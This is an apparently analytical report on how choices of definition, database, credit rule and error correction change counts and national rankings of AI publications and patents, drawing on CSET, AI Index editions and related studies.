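Methods that define AI the same way can still have a low overlap share if they miss different papers. On leading conference papers, the four methods found 44, 50, 76 and 81 percent. If their misses were unrelated, about 14 percent of the papers would be found by all four methods (0.44 × 0.50 × 0.76 × 0.81) and about 99 percent by at least one. The overlap share would then be about 14 percent, even if the methods agreed on what AI is and included no papers wrongly. Real misses are probably related, since an oddly worded abstract can cause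 several methods to miss the same paper, but the calculation shows that ordinary misses can greatly reduce the overlap share.

The overlap is still far greater than chance would produce. Field scores and the classifier have an overlap share of 39 percent, while two random selections of 2.7 million papers from this corpus would have a share of about 2 percent.

Some of the agreement is built in, however, because the cluster method relied on an older version of the classifier.

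### Finding papers that certainly belong

Overlap can't show which method is best, so Schoeberl and colleagues also tested all four on papers from leading AI conferences and papers with arXiv labels.

| Method | Conference papers found | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | F1 on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field scores | 44% | 80% | 64% | 71% |
| Keywords | 50% | 79% | 62% | 69% |
| Research clusters | 76% | 89% | 72% | 80% |
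| Trained classifier | 81% | 89% | 87% | 88% |

Field scores produced the largest set of AI papers but included the smallest share of the conference papers. Research clusters produced the smallest set but included the second-largest share. A large total is therefore weak evidence that a method covers the research that matters to analysts of frontier AI.

Both tests favour the classifier because of its training data, and the clusters share some of that advantage through an older version of the classifier. Keywords and field scores do not, so the gap between the methods may be smaller on unfamiliar papers. It would have to be much smaller for field scores to be a sensible choice for finding conference research.

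Accepting only the papers that all four methods select would probably let in few irrelevant papers, but it would capture at most 44 percent of the leading conference papers, because field scores identified only that share. Accepting every paper that any method selects would capture at least 81 percent, but it would also include all four methods' wrong selections. A reasonable middle course might be to accept the 2.6 million papers that two or more methods selected, though the researchers didn't report how many of the conference papers were among them.

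### Sub-areas with different leaders

In 2020, Murdick and colleagues compared three definitions of AI research. CSET's earlier classifier, based on SciBERT, selected 1.73 million articles, and a keyword search selected 1.08 million. A system from Elsevier, which used machine learning to weight keywords, selected 1.42 million. 504,000 articles were selected by all three, an overlap of 18.8 percent.

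Among articles in the top 1 percent by citations, the overlap rose to 32 percent, as would be expected if influential papers tend to be closer to the centre of the field. Even so, roughly two thirds of these articles, which analysts most often use to judge leadership, met only one or two of the three definitions.

Murdick and colleagues also compared their classifier with the definition that the OECD had just adopted for its AI Policy Observatory. The OECD counted 2.69 million articles, and the classifier selected only 32 percent of them, or about 860,000. Those articles were half of the classifier's own total, so both methods selected about 24 percent of the articles that at least one of them selected.

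This kind of disagreement matters most if the disputed papers come from sub-areas of AI with different leaders. The date when China passed the United States in top-cited papers varied by sub-area, as did the date when it passed the EU.

| Sub-area | China passed the EU | China passed the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Natural language processing | 2019 | Not by 2019 |

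For AI as a whole, the years were 2015 and 2018. These figures don't show China's earlier lead in vision or the continuing US lead in language.

Different countries led in different sub-areas, so a definition can change which country leads overall by changing the mix of sub-areas. Suppose Chinese institutions produce 30 percent of the top-cited vision papers and US institutions 25 percent, while for language papers the shares are 14 and 30 percent. Under a definition that includes 200 top-cited vision papers and 50 on language, China has 67 papers and the United States 65. If the definition instead includes 100 language papers, China has 74 and the United States 80.

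CSET's keyword list could skew a count in this way. It has seven English terms that begin with "image", from "image annotation" to "image retrieval", and three that begin with "natural language". Counting terms is only a rough guide, since one common term can match more papers than seven rare ones. A better check is to calculate each sub-area's share of the selected papers and see whether the leader changes when those shares change.

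### Patents

Counts of AI inventions also depend on the definition used. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applies four methods of identifying AI patents to those granted by the US Patent and Trademark Office from 1990 to 2019.

| Method | How it selects patents | AI patents | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
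| Keywords | AI terms anywhere in the patent's text | 67,187 | Speeding up |
| WIPO | Technology codes and keywords, alone or combined | 158,652 | Speeding up |
| Science citations | At least one citation to an AI paper | 178,004 | Slowing down |
| USPTO | A trained classifier covering eight components of AI | 595,047 | Slowing down |

The largest set of AI patents is almost nine times the size of the smallest. By 2019, AI accounted for between 3 and 17 percent of all newly granted US patents, depending on the method used to identify AI patents.

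At least one of the four methods selected 735,565 patents, and all four selected 10,859. Hötte and colleagues report the overlap as 1.36 percent, but dividing the two numbers gives 1.48 percent. The overlap could not have exceeded about 9 percent of the total because the keyword set was so small. The share of keyword patents that were also in all three other sets is more informative, and it was only 16 percent. Any two methods overlapped by about 20 percent or less throughout the period.

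The broad USPTO method missed about 140,500 patents that at least one of the narrower methods selected, which is more than twice the number in the whole keyword set.

The methods also produce different trends. All four show AI patenting at a higher level in recent years than in the 1990s, but growth was accelerating under two and slowing under the other two. Hötte and colleagues give the example of the British government's 2021 strategy to make the country an AI "superpower". An official evaluating such a policy could conclude that AI invention was taking off or levelling out, depending on the method.

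Some of these differences come from how the methods are designed. The keyword list includes terms related to deep learning, the approach behind much of the recent progress in AI, so it would tend to show fast recent growth. The citation method can find only patents that cite scientific papers, and about a third of US patents granted in 2019 did. The USPTO classifier also covers AI hardware, planning and control, and knowledge processing, where growth may have been slower.

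The researchers did not try to decide which method identifies AI most accurately. They asked which one best shows the features of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which improves rapidly and finds uses across the economy. One of their measures looks at where later patents that cite AI patents come from:

generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + ...)

Each s is the share of citations that comes from one class of technology, leaving out citations within the same class. Generality would be 0 if all the citations came from one class and 0.75 if they came equally from four. At the broadest level of classification, the keyword patents scored 0.76 and the USPTO patents 0.68, with the other two methods in between.

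The keyword method showed these features most strongly overall, but that is a weak reason to prefer it as a definition of AI. If an analyst chooses a method because it makes AI look most like electricity, the resulting count can't be evidence that AI is like electricity. It is sounder to use several methods and check whether a policy conclusion holds across them, as the researchers recommend.

### Disagreement about two fields at once

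Cheng and Schintler (*When AI Classifies*, 2026) found much smaller overlaps when they searched for AI papers in public administration, the study of how governments and public services work. In April 2026 they used five methods to search English-language records from 1980 onwards in Web of Science and OpenAlex.

| Database | What they searched | Papers | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Titles, abstracts and authors' keywords | 959 | 2024 |
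| Web of Science | Keywords Plus | 133 | 2024 |
| OpenAlex | Titles and abstracts | 204 | 2023 |
| OpenAlex | Concepts assigned by software | 494 | 2011 |
| OpenAlex | Keywords assigned by software | 387 | 2012 |

OpenAlex had more papers on public administration than Web of Science (about 246,000 compared with about 153,000), but searching its titles and abstracts returned far fewer AI papers than the text search in Web of Science. The 959 papers from Web of Science and the 494 found using OpenAlex's concepts shared only two DOIs.

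The history of the field also looks very different depending on the definition. The number of Web of Science papers rises steeply from about 2023, which would suggest that researchers in public administration took up AI only recently. The number of papers that OpenAlex's software labelled as AI rises almost steadily from 1980.

Definitions of AI do not explain all of this. Cheng and Schintler used almost the same search terms for titles and abstracts in both databases, but the results had only eight identifiers in common. The larger difference is probably in what counts as public administration. Web of Science classifies papers by journal or other source, while OpenAlex assigns each paper to a topic. The Web of Science text search found many papers in established public administration journals, whereas the OpenAlex search found many in social work journals.

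Comparisons within one database are fairer because the public administration papers stay the same. In OpenAlex, the text search and the assigned concepts had an overlap share of about 8 percent, as did the text search and Keywords Plus in Web of Science. These shares are still very low, which suggests that searching labels added by software can find different papers than searching the authors' own words.

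The comparison is less certain because 212 of the 494 papers found through OpenAlex's concepts had no identifiers. If all 212 were also among the 959 papers from Web of Science, the overlap share would rise from nearly zero to 17 percent, so the true share must lie between those figures.

Cheng and Schintler interpret the steady growth in OpenAlex as AI ideas gradually spreading into public administration from other fields. Misfiled papers could also explain it. The leading sources in the OpenAlex set include *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a technical journal that seems unlikely to publish studies of government, and the researchers did not check whether the papers were relevant. The two histories may not be equally reliable, because one could contain more errors. Someone would need to read a sample of the papers to find out.

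Analysts counting AI in government, hospitals or schools should vary one definition at a time. For example, they could first fix the set of public administration papers and compare ways of finding AI among them, then fix the way of finding AI and change the definition of public administration.

### Breaks in the AI Index

The AI Index has changed its method so often that comparing its editions amounts to comparing definitions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counted 496,010 AI publications for 2021. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 242,290 for 2022, up 1.1 percent from 2021. This implies about 239,700 for 2021, 52 percent fewer than the previous edition reported for the same year.

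| Edition | Year counted | AI publications | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2021 | 334,497 | CSET's corpus and classifier, English only |
| 2023 | 2021 | 496,010 | Chinese-language papers found by keyword |
| 2024 | 2022 | 242,290 | CNKI and Dimensions dropped, other databases added, new classifier |
| 2025 | 2023 | 242,740 | OpenAlex and the CSO Classifier, computer science only |

According to a footnote in the 2024 edition, the numbers differed "slightly" from the previous year's. The appendix detailed what had changed.

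The loss of Chinese-language papers explains much, but not all, of the drop. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* counted only English-language publications and still found 334,497 for 2021, about 95,000 more than the 2024 edition implies. Other changes in the 2024 edition must account for at least that difference.

The number of theses rose from about 1,100 in the 2022 edition to 29,900 in the 2023 edition, which added Chinese-language papers, and fell to 700 in the 2024 edition, which no longer included CNKI. CNKI holds many theses, so it is the likely cause of both changes.

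The count of conference papers for 2021 fell from 85,094 in the 2023 edition to 31,629 in the 2024 edition. The previous, English-only edition counted about 71,900, so Chinese-language sources can't explain most of the fall. The 2023 edition also counted 65,210 papers from preprint repositories for 2021, whereas the 2024 edition counted only 5,070 preprints for 2022. Both editions used arXiv as a source, so the corpus still included preprints. CSET may have labelled them differently or merged them with published versions, or the new classifier may have rejected more of them. These differences matter most to people studying frontier AI.

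The earlier addition of Chinese-language papers also changed the comparison between countries. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, China's share of AI journal articles for the same year, 2021, rose from 31.0 to 39.8 percent, while the US share fell from 13.7 to 10.0 percent. China's share therefore went from 2.3 times the US share to 4 times. Shares of conference papers hardly changed, with China's going from 27.6 to 26.2 percent and the US share from 16.9 to 17.2 percent.

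The editions also differ on how much the number of AI publications grew from 2010 to 2021. It rose 2.1-fold according to the 2022 edition and 2.5-fold according to the 2023 edition. The 2024 edition, which has the lowest total, implies the fastest growth, a 2.7-fold rise.

The next break is between the 2024 edition and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), although their headline totals are almost identical. The 2024 edition gave 242,290 publications for 2022, and the 2025 edition gave 242,740 for 2023. The 2025 edition reports growth of 19.7 percent over that year, which implies only about 202,800 publications for 2022. Comparing the two editions' totals would instead show almost no growth. Stanford HAI again described the differences from earlier editions as slight, though it did warn of a possible undercount.

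The 2026 edition's total of about 258,000 publications for 2024 looks like a modest further increase. Journals accounted for 62.8 percent of these publications and conferences for 23.8 percent, according to iAfrica, compared with 41.8 and 34.3 percent for 2023 in the previous edition. Researchers are unlikely to have changed their publishing habits that much in one year. It is more plausible that OpenAlex or the AI Index changed how it labels journals and conferences, and this should be ruled out before anyone reports a move away from conferences.

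The editions also differ greatly on what AI research consists of. In the 2022 edition, computer vision made up about 7 percent of AI publications and natural language processing 4 percent. In the 2025 edition, the figures were 47 and 17 percent. Most of the increase probably comes from counting rules, because CSET counted each paper only under its highest-scoring field, while the newer method lets a paper have several topics. The ratio of vision papers to language papers also rose, from 1.8 to 2.8. Some of that rise may be real, since the figures are two years apart. If the rest comes from the change of method, the new method could raise China's measured share of AI research even if its share within vision and within language stayed the same.

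## Crediting papers to countries, companies and people

Two analysts can select the same papers and still name different leaders, because they also have to decide who gets credit for each paper. Most analysts go by the authors' affiliations.

### One paper, three authors

Take a paper with two authors at US institutions and one at a Chinese institution.

| Counting rule | How it works | US credit | Chinese credit |
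|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Every country on the paper gets one credit | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional, by author | Authors share one credit equally | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fractional, by country | Countries share one credit equally | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Exclusive | A country gets credit only if no rival is on the paper | 0 | 0 |

The AI Index uses full counting. Murdick and colleagues used exclusive counting for China, the EU and the United States, so a paper with authors in two of the three counted for neither. A paper by US and Canadian authors still counted for the United States. Only 4 percent of AI articles had affiliations in more than one country, so the rule had little effect on the totals.

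How joint papers are counted can change how large a lead looks. Suppose China publishes 100 papers alone, the United States publishes 50 alone, and they write 50 together. China leads by 2 to 1 under exclusive counting (100 to 50) and by 1.5 to 1 under full counting (150 to 100). The difference is 50 papers either way. Fractional counting by author could change that difference if one country's authors usually outnumber the other's on joint papers.

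These rules matter more for the most cited papers, which often have authors in several countries. In Stanford HAI's chart of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, the ten leading countries and territories have 155 credits between them. Under fractional counting, all countries together would have only 100, and those whose papers have many foreign coauthors would lose the most.

### Citation cut-offs

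A citation cut-off determines which of the papers already classed as AI research count as important, and it can reverse a ranking.

Among AI articles published from 1991 to May 2020, Liu and colleagues found 118,000 with an author in China and 99,400 with an author in the United States. They report that 2.7 percent of China's articles and 7.1 percent of the US ones were in the world's top 1 percent by citations. The United States would therefore have had about 7,100 articles in that top group, more than twice China's 3,200, despite having fewer articles overall.

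The top-1-percent figures can't be right, however. The team's whole set contained 464,373 articles, and 1 percent of that is about 4,600, fewer than the US figure alone implies. The team may have taken the cut-off from a different set of articles or mislabelled the row. The top-10-percent figures do fit the size of the set. About 8,700 of China's articles (7.4 percent) and 15,200 of the US articles (15.3 percent) were in the top 10 percent, a US lead of 1.7 to 1.

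Pooling three decades of articles probably favours the United States, because the average US article has had longer to gather citations. US authors wrote about a third of the world's AI articles at the end of the 1990s, and China did not pass the US total until 2011. The gap was much smaller for articles from 2015 to 2019, with 13.0 percent of US articles and 11.5 percent of Chinese ones in the top 10 percent.

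With percentages that close, China needed to publish only about 13 percent more articles than the United States to have more in the top 10 percent. It almost certainly did, since the US share of the world's AI articles was steady at about 20 percent while China's was rising towards 45 percent. So a higher percentage of US articles were highly cited, but China probably had more highly cited articles. The two measures are easy to confuse because the team's heading calls these percentages each country's share of the top 10 percent.

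The AI Index's top 100 is a much stricter cut-off, covering about 0.04 percent of the AI papers it counted for 2024. The United States had 46 of these papers and China had 41, compared with 64 and 33 for 2021. China received a larger share of all citations to AI papers in 2024, with 20.6 percent to the United States' 12.6 percent.

A difference of five papers is small for a list on which Australia went from 2 papers to 14 in one year. The list for a given year can also change as citations arrive. For example, the US count for 2022 was 59 in the 2025 edition and 58 in the 2026 edition.

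The US lead in the top 100 also depends on what "China" includes. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the papers for 2024. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, presents the same data with Hong Kong as part of China, and Liu and colleagues include both Hong Kong and Macau. Adding mainland China's 41 papers to Hong Kong's 15 would double-count any papers with authors in both places, so the combined figure is between 41 and 56. If at least six of the Hong Kong papers had no mainland author, China would be ahead of the United States.

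### Why one analysis found 2018 and another 2025

In March 2019, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit, projected that China would catch up with the United States in the top 1 percent of AI papers in 2025. A year later, Murdick and colleagues found that China had already done so in 2018. They identified three differences that might explain the discrepancy.

| Choice | AI2 | Murdick and colleagues |
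|---|---|---|
| What counts as AI | Microsoft Academic Graph's "artificial intelligence" field | A classifier trained on arXiv labels |
| Which country an article belongs to | Rules based on the institution's name and website and the article's language | Institutions' locations in Web of Science and GRID, a directory of research institutions |
| Which articles are in the top 1 percent | Citation counts from one database, with no explicit rule for ties | The highest count from three databases, with all ties included |

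The two definitions of AI overlapped by only 29 percent. China overtook the United States at different times in different sub-areas, so a definition with more computer vision and less language research would tend to give an earlier date for when China moved ahead.

The two ways of assigning countries produced different results for 10 percent of articles. That is more than twice the share with affiliations in several countries, so deciding where an institution is located affected more articles than deciding how to split credit for joint articles. For example, an English-language article from a company with a ".com" address would contain little information that AI2's rules could use to assign a country.

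Ties matter because many articles have the same number of citations. In a set of 1,000 articles, the top 1 percent should contain 10. Suppose eight articles have more than 50 citations and six have exactly 50. The analyst can include all six, for a total of 14, or choose two of them. If the software takes the first two in the file, the result depends on the file's order. Including every tied article adds articles at the bottom of the top group. Since a lower citation cutoff raises China's share, Murdick and colleagues' rule for ties may have made their date slightly earlier.

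AI2's date was also a forecast, while the 2018 date came from counting published articles. When one country is slowly catching up with another, a small change in the gap can move the date a long way:

change in date = change in the gap / amount the gap closes each year

If China gains one percentage point a year on the United States, a counting choice that widens the gap by three points means China overtakes three years later. The dates in the two analyses could therefore be seven years apart even if their figures for any single year are not very different.

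Nobody has measured how much of the difference comes from each choice. Murdick and colleagues' dates moved by one to three years when they changed only the database, so the data source could explain much of the difference. To separate the causes, an analyst could run all eight combinations of the two teams' choices on the same years. Changing one choice at a time could miss interactions, since the effect of the country rules may depend on which papers the definition selects.

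### Papers with no known country

For 2024, the AI Index credits China with 17.8 percent of AI publications and the United States with 7.3 percent. The country is unknown for another 39.3 percent, more than China, the United States and Europe combined.

Dividing by only the known credits gives a fairer comparison. This raises China's share to 17.8 / (100 − 39.3), or about 29 percent, and the US share to about 12 percent. The same calculation for the previous edition, which Stanford HAI published in 2025, changes the apparent trend.

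| | 2023, from the 2025 edition | 2024, from the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% |
| China, as published | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| China, among known credits | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| United States, as published | 9.2% | 7.3% |
| United States, among known credits | 11.6% | 12.0% |

China's published share fell by more than five percentage points, but among papers credited to a known country, its share didn't change and the US share rose slightly. Stanford HAI thinks the jump in papers with an unknown country probably reflects changes in metadata coverage. The 2026 edition also reports that the US share of publications fell by three points, and much of that decline probably has the same cause.

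Leaving out the unknowns assumes that they come from the same mix of countries as the rest, and nobody knows whether they do. China's true share could be anywhere from 17.8 percent, if none of the unknowns belong to it, to 57.0 percent, if all of them do. The US share could likewise be anywhere from 7.3 to 46.5 percent.

These bounds are too wide to settle who leads. For the United States to overtake China, its share of the unknown credits would have to exceed China's by about 27 percentage points. Preprints often lack affiliations, so the mix of countries on arXiv is a reasonable guess at the mix among the unknowns. On arXiv, the US share was 25 percent and China's was 9 percent, a gap of only 16 points. Applying those percentages to the unknowns would put China at about 21 percent overall and the United States at 17 percent. Scaling them up to allow for arXiv papers with no known country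 would narrow the result to about 23 and 22 percent. China would probably still lead, but by much less than the published ratio of 2.4 to 1.

Missing country data distorts citation shares less than paper shares. In the 2025 edition, papers with no known country received 7.5 percent of citations, about a third as many per credit as other papers.

Affiliations go missing when authors leave them out, when a database can't recognise an institution's name, or when authors sign as a group. Group authorship matters most in frontier AI research, because a developer that signs a report only with a team's name may get no credit for one of its most important papers.

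### Where the 23.2 percent came from

The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave China 23.2 percent of publications and 69.7 percent of patents, and attributed both figures to the 2026 edition. They are 2023 figures from the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition gives 17.8 and 74.2 percent. The article's citation shares come from the 2026 edition, so it compares the two countries using figures from different years.

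This may be because Stanford's summary, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), mentions China's lead in publication volume without giving a percentage. A reporter who wanted one had to look elsewhere and could easily have found the previous year's figure.

The Next Web also says that Chinese entities filed the patents. But according to the 2025 edition's appendix, the index counts granted patents and credits each to the patent authority that published its earliest recorded grant. If a US company's invention gets its first patent in China, the index counts the patent as Chinese.

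Stanford HAI has also corrected the 2026 edition since publishing it. A later copy, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), lowers the journal share of AI publications from 62.8 to 47 percent. Most of the jump in journal papers described earlier was therefore an error, although the drop in the conference share remains. The country shares are the same in both copies.

### Companies and their laboratories

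A company's headquarters and its researchers may be in different countries. For the top 100 papers, the appendix to the 2025 edition assigns organisations to the country of their headquarters. A paper from Microsoft's research lab in Beijing would therefore count for the United States. The same paper could be credited to China in the index's count of all AI papers, which uses OpenAlex's country data. Some of the US lead in the top 100 may come from this difference, though the published totals don't show how much.

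The index credits notable models to countries by the affiliation on the paper, and uses an international organisation's headquarters only if the paper gives no more specific location. Although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the United Kingdom had only one notable model in 2025 from all organisations. Google, under which the index counts DeepMind's work, had 12. Most of the models that DeepMind worked on must have counted for another country, presumably the United States. Someone asking whether Britain has a frontier developer could get either answer, depending on whether they look at the laboratory or its parent company.

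Merging subsidiaries with their parent companies also changes how companies rank. If a parent company and its subsidiary each publish six papers, they rank ahead of a rival with ten only when the analyst combines them. Combining them makes sense for studying who controls the work, but keeping them separate is better for studying where researchers work and which government can regulate them.

The labels for types of organisation can also change. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the share of China's AI papers from academia fell from 84.5 to 54.7 percent, and the share from government rose from 7.0 to 25.1 percent. OpenAlex or the AI Index probably reclassified state research bodies, such as those of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, because the universities' actual share can't have fallen that much in a year.

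### Counting people

An affiliation records where an author worked at the time of a paper. A researcher who writes one paper in Beijing and the next in California counts toward both countries' totals, which is reasonable for a count of where research happens. But when a paper lacks an affiliation, OpenAlex can infer one from the author's most recent publications. If the author has moved, the new country may get credit for work done in the old one.

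Affiliation also differs from nationality, though people often use the words loosely. The 2025 edition's appendix discusses the "nationalities" of notable models' authors but assigns countries by affiliation, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American in these figures.

Counting authors by where they took their first degree can reverse the result. Suppose the three-author paper has two authors who work in the US and one who works in China, and that the author in China and one of the US-based authors took their first degrees in China. The paper has two US authors and one Chinese author when counted by employer, but one US author and two Chinese authors when counted by first degree.

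*China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an April 2025 study by Stanford HAI and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. The study traced the researchers behind five of DeepSeek's main papers and found that nearly all had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also studied at US institutions, and most of those had returned to China. These researchers count for China if they are classified by employer, but the United States would get some credit for about a quarter of them if they were classified by education.

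The study is useful for judging whether China can train its own frontier researchers, but it covers only one company. Education is a poor basis for deciding who is doing frontier work now, because educating someone ten years ago gives a country no control over what they build today.

Counts of AI talent have coverage problems too. The 2026 edition counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, and concludes that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. But the data come from the company Zeki, which identifies talent only outside China, so they can't support the comparison most readers care about, between the United States and China. Lynch and Rogelberg both repeat the conclusion without mentioning that the data exclude China. China could well have more AI talent, given that 13 of the 30 organisations with the most articles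 in Liu and colleagues' data were in mainland China and only five were in the United States.

The same edition reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent drop in the last year. About half of the total decline happened in the last year. If arrivals were 100 in 2017, they would now be 11, down 80 percent from 55 the year before, so the last year accounts for 44 of the 89 lost. The Next Web took the 80 percent drop to mean that 80 percent of the decline happened in the last year. The United States still gains more of these people than it loses.

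Even the 80 percent drop may be partly due to a delay in the data. Zeki identifies people by their research, datasets and models, so someone who moved in late 2025 may not show up as an arrival until they produce something at their new institution.

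## Estimating and correcting selection errors

A method can score well on average and still rank actors in the wrong order, because its errors may affect some of them more than others. An actor here is any country, company or university that gets credit for papers. Its count is

n = rT + f(N − T)

where n is the number of its papers that the method selects, T is its true number of AI papers, and N is its number of papers on all subjects. The method's recall for that actor is r, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of the other papers that it wrongly includes.

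Suppose two countries publish 1,000 AI papers each and the selection method produces no false positives. If recall is 0.9 for the first country and 0.5 for the second, perhaps because many of the second country's abstracts aren't in English, the method counts 900 papers for the first and 500 for the second. The first country then appears to have published 64 percent of the papers, although both published the same number. The overall scores of 100 percent precision, 70 percent recall and 82 percent F1 don't show that recall differs between the countries.

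CSET's merged corpus has some 70 million papers that aren't about AI, so a false-positive rate of 1 percent would wrongly add about 700,000 papers to the count. Most of them would be credited to whoever publishes the most on other subjects. The next table compares a specialist laboratory with a large university, assuming a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent for both.

| | AI papers | Other papers | AI papers found | Wrongly included | Count |
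|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 1 | 901 |
| University | 900 | 99,100 | 810 | 991 | 1,801 |

The laboratory publishes more AI papers, but the university's count is twice as high, even though the error rates are identical.

False positives inflate a count more when the thing being counted is rare. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find papers that use or customize foundation models, which are large pretrained models adaptable to many tasks. Without corrections, it would have overestimated adoption by 22 percent and customization by 124 percent. Only about 0.3 percent of publications in 2024 customized a model, while about twelve times as many cited one as background or used it unchanged. If 5 percent of that larger group were misclassified as customization, the measured rate would rise from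 0.3 to 0.48 percent. Missing 5 percent of the real cases would lower it only to 0.285 percent. Papers on developing frontier models are also rare, so false positives are probably a bigger problem than missed papers when counting them too.

The false-positive rate can also depend on how much text the method covers. Trišović and colleagues counted a paper as an adopter if any sentence citing a model qualified, and their language model misclassified 4.6 percent of background sentences. If those errors are independent, a paper with ten background sentences has a 38 percent chance of at least one. A keyword search that moved from abstracts to full texts would have the same problem and favour actors who write long papers.

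### Working backwards from the count

If r and f are known, the true number follows from the count. Expanding the formula gives n = rT + fN − fT, so n − fN = (r − f)T, and

T = (n − fN) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example above, it recovers the true counts of (901 − 11) / 0.89 = 1,000 papers for the laboratory and (1,801 − 1,000) / 0.89 = 900 for the university.

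With real data, the corrected count can depend heavily on a false-positive rate, f, that nobody has measured for the papers being counted. CSET's classifier selected 2.71 million of the roughly 62 million papers with English text. If recall is 87 percent, as measured on arXiv, the estimated number of AI papers is 1.7 million with the arXiv false-positive rate of 2 percent, and 2.8 million with a rate of 0.5 percent. With a rate above about 4.4 percent, the estimate is negative.

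A known weakness of the formula is that it can produce negative estimates, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless. The usual remedy is to replace them with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does, but such a zero is weak evidence that an actor has no AI papers. Trišović and colleagues used a different correction, which occasionally exceeded the number of observed papers. In those cases they reported growth rates but no totals.

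The formula cannot correct a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines automated checks on AI agents, points out that when a checker flags nothing, no reweighting can recover the cases it missed. Both keyword lists tested earlier missed the GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 reports, so they would give a count of zero to any developer whose reports all read like those two.

For rankings, the most serious mistake is to use one pair of error rates for everybody. Dividing both countries' counts in the first example by the average recall of 0.7 gives 1,286 and 714 papers, which corrects the total but leaves the split at 64 to 36.

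Correcting two groups with the same error rates can make a comparison between them worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to language models that grade other models' answers. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower in one grader's raw marks. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With separate error rates, the interval included zero, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

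That interval is wide because the estimate divides by r − f. As r approaches f, the method becomes little better than chance and the denominator approaches zero, which magnifies small errors in the inputs.

If error rates are equal, comparing the AI share of each actor's output is safer than comparing counts. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the measured difference between two groups equals the true difference multiplied by r − f. With the rates used for the laboratory and the university, true shares of 10 and 6 percent would produce a measured gap of 3.6 points instead of 4, and the larger share would still measure larger.

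### Checking papers by hand

To estimate precision, someone reads a random sample of the selected papers. The sample size for a margin of error d, at 95 percent confidence, is about

1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected precision. For a precision near 90 percent and a margin of five points, that is about 140 papers. Halving the margin takes four times as many. A ranking needs the figure for each actor, so ten countries would take about 1,400 papers.

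The estimated precision of a search also depends on what the reader counts as AI. Gao and Wang checked 100 papers that their term search had selected, judged 17 to be false positives, and reported precision of about 83 percent. Of the other 83 papers, 69 were applications of AI and only 14 belonged to an AI field in Microsoft's database. A reader who wanted only research that develops AI might put the precision nearer 14 percent.

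Recall is harder to estimate because it requires reading papers that the method did not select. Gao and Wang estimated theirs from 100 papers with AI-related labels on arXiv, which is weak evidence of recall for AI papers that never appeared there. In *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026) used a language model to sort 22,936 articles into biology and other subjects, then checked both groups by reading 150 abstracts from each without knowing which group an abstract came from.

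| | Articles | Biology in the sample | Estimated biology articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected as biology | 7,285 | 142 of 150 | 6,896 |
| Not selected | 15,651 | 16 of 150 | 1,669 |

Recall is therefore about 6,896 / (6,896 + 1,669), or 81 percent. Allowing only for sampling error in the second group, the range is roughly 74 to 88 percent.

A corpus like CSET's has some 70 million unselected papers, and almost none are about AI. If a method has correctly found 2.4 million AI papers, and 1 percent of the unselected papers are also about AI, it has missed 700,000 and its recall is 77 percent. A sample of 150 unselected papers would then have a 22 percent chance of containing no AI papers, which would suggest perfect recall. Even if a sample of 1,000 contained the expected ten, recall could plausibly be from 65 to 88 percent.

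Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that this gives people who evaluate their own searches a perverse incentive to keep the sample small. Small samples can also bias the recall estimates. In one of Webber's scenarios, with 100 documents read from each side, true recall was 25 percent but the estimates averaged 31 percent.

An analyst could use the same reading time better by dividing the unselected papers into groups and sampling more heavily where AI papers are likely to be. In CSET's corpus, at least one of the other three methods selected about 2.3 million papers that the classifier did not. An analyst could read several hundred of those and several hundred of the remaining 68 million, multiply the share of AI papers in each sample by the size of its group, and add the results.

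### Estimating the total from two searches

Capture–recapture seems to offer a way to estimate what was missed without reading anything. Biologists developed it to count fish and waterfowl, and Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply it to literature searches. If search A finds half of the papers that search B found, it has presumably found half of all the relevant papers. The estimated total is

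T ≈ (papers found by A × papers found by B) / papers found by both

In one medical review, two readers found 177 and 265 relevant papers, including 171 that both found. Webster and Kemp's refined formula for estimating how many relevant papers both readers missed gives about four.

CSET's keywords selected 2.49 million papers and its classifier 2.71 million, with about 1.37 million in both sets. The formula gives

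2.49 × 2.71 / 1.37 ≈ 4.9 million AI papers

CSET's four methods together selected 5 million papers, more than the estimated total. Either some of those papers aren't about AI or the estimate is too low, and probably both.

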